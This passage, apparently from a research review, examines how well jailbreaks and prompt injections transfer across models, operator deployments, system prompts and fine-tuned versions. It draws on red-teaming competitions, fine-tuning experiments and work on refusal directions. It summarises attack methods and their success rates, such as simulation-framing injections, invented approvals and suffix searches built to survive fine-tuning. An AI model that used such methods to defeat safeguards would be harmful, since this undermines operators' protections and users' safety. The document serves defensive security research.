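The largest body of evidence on attacks aimed at a particular deployment comes from a public competition held between 8 March and 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents in 44 simulated deployments, which ran on 22 models.

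Each deployment had its own instructions, tools and forbidden outcome. One agent was a medical clerk that could look up 100 patients' records but was allowed to discuss only the current user's. Another sold insulin and had to keep to a legal price limit. A third screened job applications, and the attacker aimed to get an unqualified candidate a high score by hiding text in a CV.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Participants could see the agent's replies and try again, so the results show that adaptive attackers could break all the simulated deployments. They don't show that an attack that worked on one deployment would work on another.

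The competition also supplied attacks for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). Zou, Lin and colleagues screened the successful attacks with a stricter judge and selected up to five for each combination of scenario and model, for a total of 4,700. They needed the stricter judge because some participants had satisfied the automatic one without doing what the scenario required. For example, in a scenario where the agent must not write French, one participant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times.

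### Carrying an attack to another model or another deployment

The team used these attacks to study two kinds of transfer. Transfer between models is when an attack also works on the same deployment running a different model, such as the medical clerk with its instructions and tools unchanged. Transfer between scenarios is when the attack also works on a different deployment of the same model, such as the insulin seller instead of the medical clerk. Transfer between scenarios is more relevant here because the hypothesis concerns many deployments of one model.

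Attacks often transferred between models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou put the rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten a robust model were more likely to work on others, and models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. The benchmark used attacks that had already worked on some model in the same scenario. One attack per scenario broke a model in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten per scenario broke most models in nearly all of them. An operator who replaces the model but leaves the rest of the product unchanged therefore can't count on old attacks to stop working.

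Transfer between scenarios was less common. Zou, Lin and colleagues report that most attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and one model. To find the exceptions, they converted each successful single-message attack into numbers that represent its meaning, then looked for near-identical attacks that had worked in different scenarios. Some templates had worked in many scenarios with only small edits. One template, in which the attacker changed only the harmful task, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

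The 58% is strong evidence that one attack can work across very different deployments of the same model. It is not a typical rate, because the team chose this template as one that transferred well. The search for near-identical attacks can't give a typical rate either, because it covered only successful attacks, and a template that worked in five scenarios may have failed in 30 others.

The result also doesn't measure whether a fixed jailbreak transfers, because each scenario has its own forbidden outcome. An attacker moving from the medical clerk to the insulin seller must change at least the requested action. If the edited attack fails, the new operator's instructions may have stopped it, or the model may refuse the new request more firmly. A cleaner test would send the same attack to several operators' agents with the same tools and the same forbidden outcome.

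### Newer models and repeated trials

Gray Swan later ran a similar competition on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Attackers could not talk to the agent and had to plant prompt injections in places such as emails, web pages or code files. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts across 13 models and 41 scenarios. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

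One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's instructions as the simulation's controls. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary from the US government centre that helped to analyse the data, suggests that such attacks exploit a shared weakness in how models follow instructions. But only five templates worked in at least three scenarios. They account for 117 attacks, less than 5% of those analysed, and four of the five each came from a single participant. A template may therefore have worked in many scenarios partly because one person kept trying it in new ones.

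Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, including the one each attack had originally worked on. Many failed when repeated on the same model in the same scenario. On Claude and GPT models, and on some of the weaker models, at least half of the attacks that had originally worked did so again. If a study tries each attack only once per deployment, many of the failures may therefore be due to chance rather than customisation. Some of the custom GPTs that resisted a prompt would presumably have complied on a second try.

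The reruns also showed that attacks can transfer between two models much better in one direction than the other. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The system-message experiment on older models found a similar asymmetry between stricter and looser messages on a single model.

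A smaller experiment measured the effect of chance more carefully. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 successful attacks on simulated agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, then replayed each one three times on all three models. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of replays on the original model and 11.8% on the other two. A stricter definition of success in the replays may partly explain why the rate on the original model was below 100%, but it would affect all three models, so the large drop between models mostly comes from changing the model. The experiment did not test changing the operator's instructions while keeping the model the same.

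### Many defenders on one model

AgentBeats Security Arena, which Jain and colleagues organised in March and April 2026, came closer than any other competition to the situation in the hypothesis. Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Teams wrote the software around it, which assembled the prompts, kept track of the exchange and processed the model's answers. The organisers then set 21 attackers and 20 defenders from the teams, plus one attacker and one defender of their own, against each other in 21 scenarios the teams had not seen.

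Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 valid battles, or about 20%. The success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points between defenders, although all of them used the same weights and faced the same scenarios. The system an operator builds around a model can therefore make a large difference, even against attackers who adapt. But ordinary customisation probably gives less protection, because most operators are trying to build a useful product, while these teams were trying to resist attacks. The competition also doesn't measure transfer, because each attacker wrote new attacks during the battle.

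Some methods of persuasion worked in several different deployments. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, an article from Lambda, the cloud company where the organisers work, groups 1,433 winning attacks by their method of persuasion. Four methods accounted for 46% of the attacks and together won in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One was to invent a prior approval, which worked on an agent that checked expenses and on another that reordered industrial supplies. Each of the other six methods was concentrated in a single scenario.

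That 46% is much higher than the share of reusable templates in the Gray Swan competition, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Lambda's groups contain attacks that share an approach and can differ completely in wording. An attacker who reuses an approach still has to write a version for each deployment, though that is easier than starting from nothing. Lambda also describes two teams whose rankings changed sharply when the organisers moved from the public practice scenarios to unseen ones. The team that fell had built specialised attacks for each type of scenario, while the team that rose chose from a general set of methods as the battle went on.

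Exact wording also seemed to matter. About 9% of the successful attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. Lambda attributes these failures to the change in wording, but some may be due to chance, because unchanged attacks often fail when repeated.

In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues tested whether changing the instructions alone would protect agents on frontier models. They told the agent to distrust later additions that contradicted the main material, and let Claude Opus 4.6 attack it with up to 15 attempts per battle. Across six scenarios and three defending models, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. The improvement varied widely between scenarios. When the attacker forged a message to get a rejected research paper accepted, successes fell from 13 in 45 battles to none. When the agent had to protect a previous user's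 password, they stayed at 18 in 45. The new instruction helped little there because the attacker didn't need to contradict anything. In one battle from the team's main tests, Opus refused to hand over the password and then included it in an explanation of how to format a database connection.

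## Whether jailbreaks found on a base model work on its fine-tuned versions

An automatic search fits its jailbreaks to a model's weights, which fine-tuning changes and a new system prompt does not. Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which the attacker has the base model's weights and never queries the fine-tuned target. In their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning disabled roughly half of the jailbreaks from a standard search, but far fewer of those from an attack designed to survive fine-tuning.

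### Eight base models, forty fine-tuned versions

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They trained each model separately on five public datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. Each dataset has between 8,000 and 80,000 examples, and training used each example once. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests that came without a jailbreak.

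The team took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, searched for a jailbreak for each one on the base model, and then tried the results on the five fine-tuned versions. For comparison, they also ran the search directly on each fine-tuned version, with full access to its weights.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the suffix search used in the 2023 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rates for the fine-tuned versions are averages over all five versions.

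| Base model | Found and tested on the base | Found on the base, works on both it and the fine-tuned version | Found and tested on the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 |
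| Baichuan2-7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 |

Jailbreaks found on the base Llama-2-7B succeeded on 24.4% of requests to its fine-tuned versions, about half the 47.4% success rate of searching for jailbreaks directly on those versions. Across the eight models, jailbreaks from the base model succeeded 32% to 56% as often as the direct search. For AutoDAN, the method that evolves prompts written by people, they succeeded 39% to 79% as often.

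When run directly on the fine-tuned versions, GCG succeeded about as often as it did on the base models, with a difference of less than six points in every case. Fine-tuning changed which suffixes worked, but it did not make the models harder to jailbreak with this method. To run GCG on a deployment, however, an attacker needs its weights, which an operator can keep private.

The subject of the fine-tuning data made little difference. On Llama-2-7B, jailbreaks carried over at rates of 21% to 27% across the five datasets, with a rate of 25% for the version fine-tuned on mathematics.

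### The share of jailbreaks that survive

The retained share is the carried-over rate divided by the success rate on the base model, which Tan and colleagues report in an appendix. The ratio of carried-over to direct success is different because it compares jailbreaks found on the base model with other jailbreaks found on the fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning made a model much easier to attack, the direct rate would rise and this ratio would fall, even if every jailbreak from the base model still worked. The table shows the retained share, in per cent, for GCG, AutoDAN and the team's own attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP).

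| Base model | GCG | AutoDAN | PGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54 | 34 | 80 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 56 | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 40 | 79 | 89 |
| Qwen-7B | 37 | 64 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 72 | 86 |
| Gemma-7B | 38 | 52 | 67 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 55 | 58 | 86 |

For GCG, the retained share is close to the ratio of carried-over to direct success because the search succeeded about as often on the base models as on the fine-tuned ones. The AutoDAN figures for Llama 2 are unreliable because the attack succeeded on only 18 requests against the smaller base model and 5 against the larger one.

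The hypothesis is partly right about GCG. Between 44% and 64% of GCG jailbreaks failed after fine-tuning, although some of these failures are probably due to chance. The team doesn't report rerunning the jailbreaks on the unchanged base models, which would show how many.

Even so, fine-tuning on thousands of examples seems to have disrupted jailbreaks less than one paragraph of safety instructions did. In the system-message experiment, only 7% of the jailbreaks found on Llama-2-7b-chat without a system message still worked with the long message, while 54% of the GCG suffixes still worked after the same model was fine-tuned. The two experiments used different attacks and judges, so the gap is only suggestive.

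### An attack designed to survive fine-tuning

PGP favours prompts whose effect on the base model's internal activity resembles that of jailbreaks known to work on other fine-tuned versions. Its prompts worked on both the base and the fine-tuned version for 63% to 89% of requests, depending on the base model. On all eight base models, PGP did better without access to the fine-tuned versions than GCG did with full access. The results were similar on two other sets of harmful requests, at 54% to 88% on HarmBench and 69% to 93% on MaliciousInstruct.

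PGP does better partly because it is a stronger attack on the base models, where it succeeded on 82% to 100% of requests, compared with 24% to 72% for GCG. But its retained share is also higher, at 67% to 89%, so its jailbreaks transfer better to the fine-tuned versions.

Jailbreaks from SCAV also often survive fine-tuning, with a retained share of 49% to 83% in the same experiment. SCAV is an earlier method than PGP that also uses the model's internal activity, but it was not built for fine-tuned targets. The heavy losses with GCG may therefore be due as much to GCG itself as to fine-tuning.

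Tan and colleagues also tested an attacker who can query the deployment. On the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, adding queries raised PGP's average success rate from 69.6% to 79.4%. PAIR and TAP, which relied on queries alone, never exceeded 5%. Knowing the base model helped the attacker much more than querying the deployment did, at least for Llama-2-7B, which PAIR and TAP could hardly jailbreak even before fine-tuning.

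Two people read 50 successful PGP responses from one fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37, while the other 13 were vague, incomplete or buried in role-play. None of the 50 was gibberish. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of the reported successes would give an attacker little of practical use.

### Other ways of changing the weights

Tan and colleagues' main experiment used full fine-tuning, which can alter every weight in a model. Many operators change a model less, so the team repeated the PGP attack on models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method used in Microsoft's fine-tuning service. LoRA added only about 0.06% as many parameters as the full model has. PGP succeeded on 66% to 85% of requests, compared with 62% to 83% after full fine-tuning on the same data. On each of the eight models, the success rate with LoRA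 was the same or up to four percentage points higher.

Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, had no consistent effect on the success rate. The changes ranged from a fall of five points to a rise of six, and with only 100 requests per model, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

Preference training had a clearer effect. After fine-tuning the models on general instructions, the team trained them further to produce answers that a separate reward model scored highly. PGP's success rate fell by 5 to 13 percentage points on all eight models but was still between 54% and 76%. The extra training may have moved the weights further from the base model, or it may have rewarded refusals, and the experiment doesn't show which caused the fall.

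Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data also helped only modestly. When the team mixed in 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, PGP's success fell by 3 to 20 points. Training against the attack itself can be much more effective. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports average success below 0.01% for suffix attacks after a LoRA adjustment built to defeat them. A small change to the weights can evidently stop these jailbreaks, but ordinary customisation isn't designed to do that.

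### How closely the experiment matches operators' products

Tan and colleagues also tested PGP on a few models outside the main range, including two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. It succeeded on 52% to 64% of requests against the fine-tuned versions of these two, a lower rate than on most of the smaller models. They don't give success rates for the unmodified versions, so it is unclear whether fewer jailbreaks survived fine-tuning or fewer worked in the first place. They also used only LoRA to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter models, because full fine-tuning at that size costs too much. Full fine-tuning might stop more jailbreaks on these models, although it made almost no difference on the smaller ones.

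The training data is another limit. Operators often fine-tune on private records from one narrow field, or train the model to answer in a fixed format, and either might change its behaviour more than a public set of general instructions does. Five datasets per base model is also a small sample. But PGP's success rate stayed fairly stable when the team changed the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the template for the training examples. It also reached 65% on a version of Llama-2-7B trained on difficult reasoning problems.

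Real products often combine fine-tuning with an operator's own system prompt, but none of these deployments did. The closest test added a general safety reminder to the system prompt of the fine-tuned models. PGP's success fell by 2 to 8 points on the fine-tuned versions of seven of the eight base models, and by 19 points on those of Qwen2.5-7B. A prompt that sets a role or restricts the subject could have a different effect, as such prompts did on models without fine-tuning.

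The results also apply mainly to products built on open-weight models. GCG and PGP both need the base model's weights, so an attacker could not use them directly on GPT-4.1 to find jailbreaks for fine-tuned versions of it.

### Whether the attacker needs the right base model

Tan and colleagues found that GCG jailbreaks worked better on a fine-tuned model when they came from its own base than from an unrelated model, as expected if fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base. The same was true of PGP in most cases. But PGP prompts from an unrelated base often still succeeded on more than 60% of requests, so much of PGP's success doesn't depend on a shared base. Prompts found on Llama-2-13B were an exception, with an average success rate of only about 37% on models derived from other bases. Those found on Qwen-7B even worked better on DeepSeek's fine-tuned versions than on Qwen's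 own.

An attacker may also be able to start from a fine-tuned version instead of the base model. When the team ran PGP on one fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B and tried the prompts on the others, it found moderate but consistent transfer between all five. A jailbreak developed against one operator's fine-tuned model could therefore work on another operator's, if the attacker can obtain the first model's weights.

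*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier study, tested merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned versions without further training. It used six of the same base models and the same kinds of fine-tuning data. GCG suffixes found on the base model worked on 11% to 24% of requests. A new attack, designed to work across a whole family of merged models, reached 61% to 89%, but was much weaker on models merged from a different base. These rates count any success on the target, even if the prompt failed on the model where the search took place, so they don't measure what share of working jailbreaks carried over. The study extends the earlier result to merged models, but it is not an independent replication because the two teams overlap.

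The best-controlled evidence on the effect of a shared base model comes from much smaller models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-parameter models that had completed general pretraining but not safety training. They made two separate versions of each with the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections 20 times each on all 150 resulting models.

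Prompts that got past a model's refusals at least nine times in ten were equally reliable on its twin, which had the same pretraining, in 75.0% of cases. The figure fell to 60.9% on a model from a separate pretraining run with the same data, and to 58.7% on one from a run with different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of twin pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

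Which jailbreaks work best on a model therefore depends a good deal on the pretrained model it was built from. But reordering the training examples is a much smaller change than an operator's fine-tuning, so the 75% figure is not an estimate for real deployments. It is more useful as a warning about measurement, since a quarter of the jailbreaks that were reliable on one model missed the nine-in-ten threshold on a nearly identical one, partly because 20 tries give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

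The same experiment suggests that public jailbreaks in ordinary language can also transfer well between models from different pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on each model and tried them on models from other runs. The prompts worked about 7% less often if the data was the same and 8% less often if it was different. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but when two of the researchers labelled results for four of the models themselves, the labels also matched more closely between twins than between models from separate runs.

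Optimised suffixes seem to depend more on the model family. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to find prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The injections succeeded 48% to 61% of the time on that model, depending on whether each injection covered one task or many. They succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Qwen3-32B is not a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may just resist these attacks better.

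The model family matters less with other attacks. *JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts found on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on average on 37.7% of requests against the smaller Qwen2.5-3B and on 24% to 50% against four Llama models. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were again among the most resistant. An operator therefore can't assume that hiding the base model's name will stop old jailbreaks.

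### Fine-tuned models that read images

Fine-tuning had a larger effect on attacks that use images. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. In these models, an image encoder converts a picture into numbers, and a projector passes those numbers to a language model. The team optimised images on the base model to make it comply with harmful requests, then tested the same images on fine-tuned versions.

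The table gives percentage success rates on 520 AdvBench requests. The ranges for ordinary adversarial images cover four limits on how much the attacker could alter the image. The other columns show results for an attack that pairs a text instruction with an image designed to keep working under random changes to the encoder.

| Parts fine-tuned | Ordinary images, 2B | Designed attack, 2B | Ordinary images, 7B | Designed attack, 7B |
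|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 80–95 | 99.7 | 85–99 | 99.7 |
| Language model | 27–52 | 98.9 | 41–71 | 93.1 |
| Language model and projector | 24–47 | 99.2 | 43–65 | 92.6 |
| Language model and image encoder | 0 | 96.7 | 0 | 89.2 |
| Everything | 0 | 96.4 | 0 | 86.5 |

The zeros are the strongest support for the hypothesis in any of these experiments. Ordinary images that had worked almost every time on the base model stopped working completely once fine-tuning changed the encoder. But the training data was 3,927 examples intended to improve the model's reasoning about safety, which is not ordinary customisation. Safety training alone doesn't explain the zeros, since many images still worked when the same data changed only the language model. However, the experiment can't show whether benign data would have had the same effect on the encoder.

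The team tested benign data on the 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning only its language model on 205,000 general examples. Ordinary images then succeeded 4% to 35% of the time, a larger drop than after the safety training. This result depends heavily on how the team counted successes, because a response had to contain a particular phrase of agreement and no standard refusal phrase. If responses only had to avoid refusing, 76% to 91% would count as successes. But this higher rate doesn't show that the images still worked, because the fine-tuned model failed to refuse 45% of the harmful requests without any attack.

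The strict count also favours the designed attack, because its text instruction pushes the model towards the required phrase. But the text alone succeeded on only about 2% of requests against the fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, so it can't account for the 86.5%. In a separate test without the instruction, the same model had to continue passages likely to provoke toxic text. It wrote something toxic 58% of the time with the designed image, 15% with no image and 8% to 11% with the ordinary attack images, so only the designed image still worked after fine-tuning.

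However, the designed images worked poorly on GPT-4o and on Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. Moving to a new base model may therefore protect an operator from an image attack that fine-tuning the old model would not have stopped.

### Steering a fine-tuned model's decisions

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) examines a case closer to that of an attacker who wants to subvert a particular deployment. It tests Laya, a small open model that reads a text, such as a support ticket, and chooses from a list of options. The attacker adds words to the text to make the model choose a particular wrong option. Khan and P sent the same attacks to the released model and to versions they had fine-tuned.

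Across five types of inserted text, the attacks succeeded on average 56% of the time on the released model, 31% on one fine-tuned version and 22% on another that was also trained on other languages. The same attack was the most effective on both the released model (86%) and the first fine-tuned version (61%). These averages don't measure what share of the attacks that worked on the released model also worked on the fine-tuned versions, because the researchers wrote the attacks in advance instead of selecting ones that worked on the released model.

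The model may have learned to resist these attacks directly from its training data, rather than only as a side effect of customisation. Of the 2,818 training examples for the first version, 109 contained attempts to steer the answer. Laya is far smaller than a chat model and writes no text, so the rates may not apply to ordinary assistants.

When Khan and P put a text-cleaning filter in front of the first fine-tuned version, 34 attack strings succeeded 18% of the time on average. But an attacker who could try all 34 on each text and keep the best one succeeded 84% of the time.

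## Why attacks carry over: what customised versions share inside

PGP, the attack that best survived fine-tuning, selects prompts by their effect on the base model's internal activity. Its success suggests that a base model and its customised versions process a jailbreak in much the same way. Several teams have looked for internal patterns that would explain this. Their findings fit many of the measured success rates, but most of the evidence is correlational.

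### The refusal direction

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The last token's hidden state determines how the model is likely to begin its answer, so it must reflect whatever in the input leads the model to refuse or comply.

Researchers treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. If the hidden states for refusals tend to fall on one side of a flat boundary and those for compliant answers on the other, a simple classifier called a linear probe can find the boundary. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains information about whether the model refuses, but not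 that the model uses this information.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that models do use it. According to the summary in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), removing one direction from the hidden states of several open models restored abilities that safety training was meant to suppress. Adding the direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the hidden states and the behaviour changed with them.

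Different jailbreaks may also exploit a common mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken other classes with quite different content. They also found that effective jailbreaks made the prompt register as noticeably less harmful in the model's internal activity.

### How one jailbreak can both fail and work

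The position of a hidden state *h* along a direction *u* is its projection. If *u* has length 1 and there are *d* dimensions,

*p* = *h* · *u* = *h*₁*u*₁ + *h*₂*u*₂ + … + *h*_d*u*_d.

In the simplest version of the account, the model refuses when *p*, the projection of its hidden state along the refusal direction, is above some threshold. An invented two-dimensional example shows how a system prompt can determine whether a jailbreak works. Let the refusal direction be (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold 2. A harmful request on its own produces the hidden state (3, 4), whose projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the model refuses.

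A stricter system prompt shifts the hidden state by (1, 1), which adds 1.4 to the projection. A looser one shifts it by (−1, −0.5), which subtracts 1. Each jailbreak then adds a shift of (−2, −2) if it is weak, (−3, −2) if moderate and (−4, −4) if strong. The table gives the projection of the sum.

| | Default | Stricter prompt | Looser prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 5.0 (refuses) | 6.4 (refuses) | 4.0 (refuses) |
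| Weak jailbreak | 2.2 (refuses) | 3.6 (refuses) | 1.2 (complies) |
| Moderate jailbreak | 1.6 (complies) | 3.0 (refuses) | 0.6 (complies) |
| Strong jailbreak | −0.6 (complies) | 0.8 (complies) | −1.6 (complies) |

The moderate jailbreak works by default but fails under the stricter prompt, as the hypothesis predicts. The weak one fails by default but works under the looser prompt. Without a jailbreak, the model refuses in all three cases.

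Some large changes have no effect on refusal. A system prompt that shifted the hidden state by (4, −3) would move it further than either of the other prompts, but the projection would stay at 5. Such a prompt could greatly change the model's tone or subject without changing its refusals.

The example assumes that a jailbreak adds the same shift under every system prompt, but the system prompt evidently also changes how the model responds to the jailbreak text itself. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the neurotic persona raised PAIR's success on Llama-3.1-8B from 4% to 12% and lowered LAA's from 90% to 72%. If each jailbreak's shift were the same under every system prompt, a prompt that helped one attack on a model would never hinder another. Fine-tuning could change even more, because new weights can move the starting point, the boundary and the jailbreak's shift.

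### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

If jailbreaks work by moving hidden states, they should transfer best between models that represent text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the request. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score over the ten responses and counted it as successful if at least one response scored 0.5 or higher.

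To compare two models, the team gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded a hidden state about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest hidden states in each model. The similarity of the models is then

similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model.

Each model has a million such links. If two models share 600,000 of them, they have 1.4 million distinct links in total, and their similarity is about 0.43.

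When two models were highly similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would succeed on the other. For less similar pairs, it was sometimes a good guide and sometimes a poor one. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This result concerns predicting which jailbreaks will transfer, not what share of them do.

Similar models tend to have similar training data and developers, and either could explain the correlation. So Angell and colleagues also tried to make models more alike. They trained one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and strong jailbreaks then transferred better from the trained model to the one it had copied, whether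 they came from a fixed set or were newly optimised on the trained model.

The experiment shows that learning from harmless answers can make jailbreaks transfer better. It is weaker evidence that similar hidden states are the cause, because the training also made the models' answers more alike. Transfer also didn't rise at the same pace as similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. The team suggests this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

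The final version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. This would make sense if ordinary language affects most models in similar ways, while cipher attacks depend on the quirks of a few.

None of the 20 models was an operator's customised version of another, so the study did not measure how well jailbreaks transfer to such versions. Its results do suggest that jailbreaks should transfer well to a lightly fine-tuned model, which is presumably much closer to its base than Llama is to Qwen.

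### Predicting which jailbreaks survive fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues used GCG to search for jailbreaks for 400 harmful requests on each base model, recorded the base model's hidden states for the resulting prompts, and tried the prompts on its fine-tuned versions. They then trained linear probes on the results from all but one version and used them to predict which prompts would work on the remaining one.

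For Llama-2-7B, the predictions became more accurate at deeper layers, levelling off at about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer. This pattern held even when the remaining version was fine-tuned on mathematics. The probe used no hidden states from any fine-tuned model, so a jailbreak's chance of surviving seems to depend partly on something already detectable in the base model.

There are two reasons to treat the 75% with caution. Tan and colleagues count a prompt as transferable only if it works on both models, so a prompt that never worked on the base model gets the same label as one that stopped working after fine-tuning. Unless the team first removed the prompts that failed on the base model, the probe may have partly learned which prompts work at all. The team also doesn't say whether the test prompts were new to the probe. If they weren't, the probe could have scored well by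 memorising which prompts had worked on the other versions.

Tan and colleagues hypothesise that safety training concentrates in certain parts of the model's representation, and that ordinary fine-tuning leaves those parts mostly intact. On this account, the jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning are the ones that push the hidden state out of those parts. PGP's results give this some support, because prompts chosen with the help of probes survived fine-tuning more often than ordinary GCG prompts did.

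### Refusal and system prompts

Park and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across system prompts, using LAA on Llama-2-13B. They recorded the hidden state just before the model began each answer, for 50 requests under the default system prompt and five personas. They then trained a probe to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, and they call the resulting axis refusal-related. Across the six system prompts, the average position on this axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the jailbreak success rate.

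That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe was trained on the same successes and failures used to calculate the success rates. Suppose a probe placed every success at +1 and every failure at −1. Under a system prompt with success rate *s*, the average position would be *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1. The correlation between average position and success rate would then be exactly 1, even if the axis had nothing to do with refusal.

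A better test is to apply the same axis to system prompts the probe never saw. On the 15 job-role prompts, the correlation fell to 0.61, so position on the axis accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates. When the team trained a new probe on those prompts, the correlation rose to 0.85. Park and colleagues suggest that prompts from the same collection share a template, which a probe can exploit.

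On Llama-2-7B, ten paraphrases of the same persona were closer together on the axis than different personas were, so the axis seems to reflect a persona's meaning more than its wording.

These hidden states come from the end of the whole input, so they don't show how much of the shift came from the system prompt and how much from the jailbreak. Park and colleagues cite separate evidence on the system prompt's effect from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that safety instructions can move hidden states toward refusal. A persona might also do this unintentionally.

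Park and colleagues do not claim that position on the axis causes jailbreaks to succeed or fail. Researchers could test this by taking a deployment where a jailbreak fails, moving its hidden state along the axis to the base model's position, and checking whether the jailbreak then works.

### Strong attacks and overfitted ones

If the account is right, light customisation should leave strong jailbreaks working, disable many that barely worked before, and let through some that had narrowly failed.

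The results for system prompts mostly fit this explanation. In Park and colleagues' tests, seven pairs of model and attack had a default success rate above 80%, and in five of them no persona changed the rate by more than ten percentage points. In the other two, LAA on Llama-3-8B and LAA on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell by as much as 16 and 52 points respectively. LAA's jump from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B also fits, if many of the failed attempts had come close to working. However, any explanation in which some attacks are stronger than others would predict much the same results.

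The results after fine-tuning are harder to explain by strength alone. The table shows, in per cent, how seven attacks from Tan and colleagues' experiment performed on DeepSeek-7B and its fine-tuned versions.

| Attack | Works on the base | Works on both | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 100 | 78.6 | 79 |
| TUJA | 96 | 38.2 | 40 |
| SCAV | 92 | 76.4 | 83 |
| DSN | 84 | 35.4 | 42 |
| Guiding-GCG | 81 | 34.0 | 42 |
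| IRIS | 77 | 35.0 | 45 |
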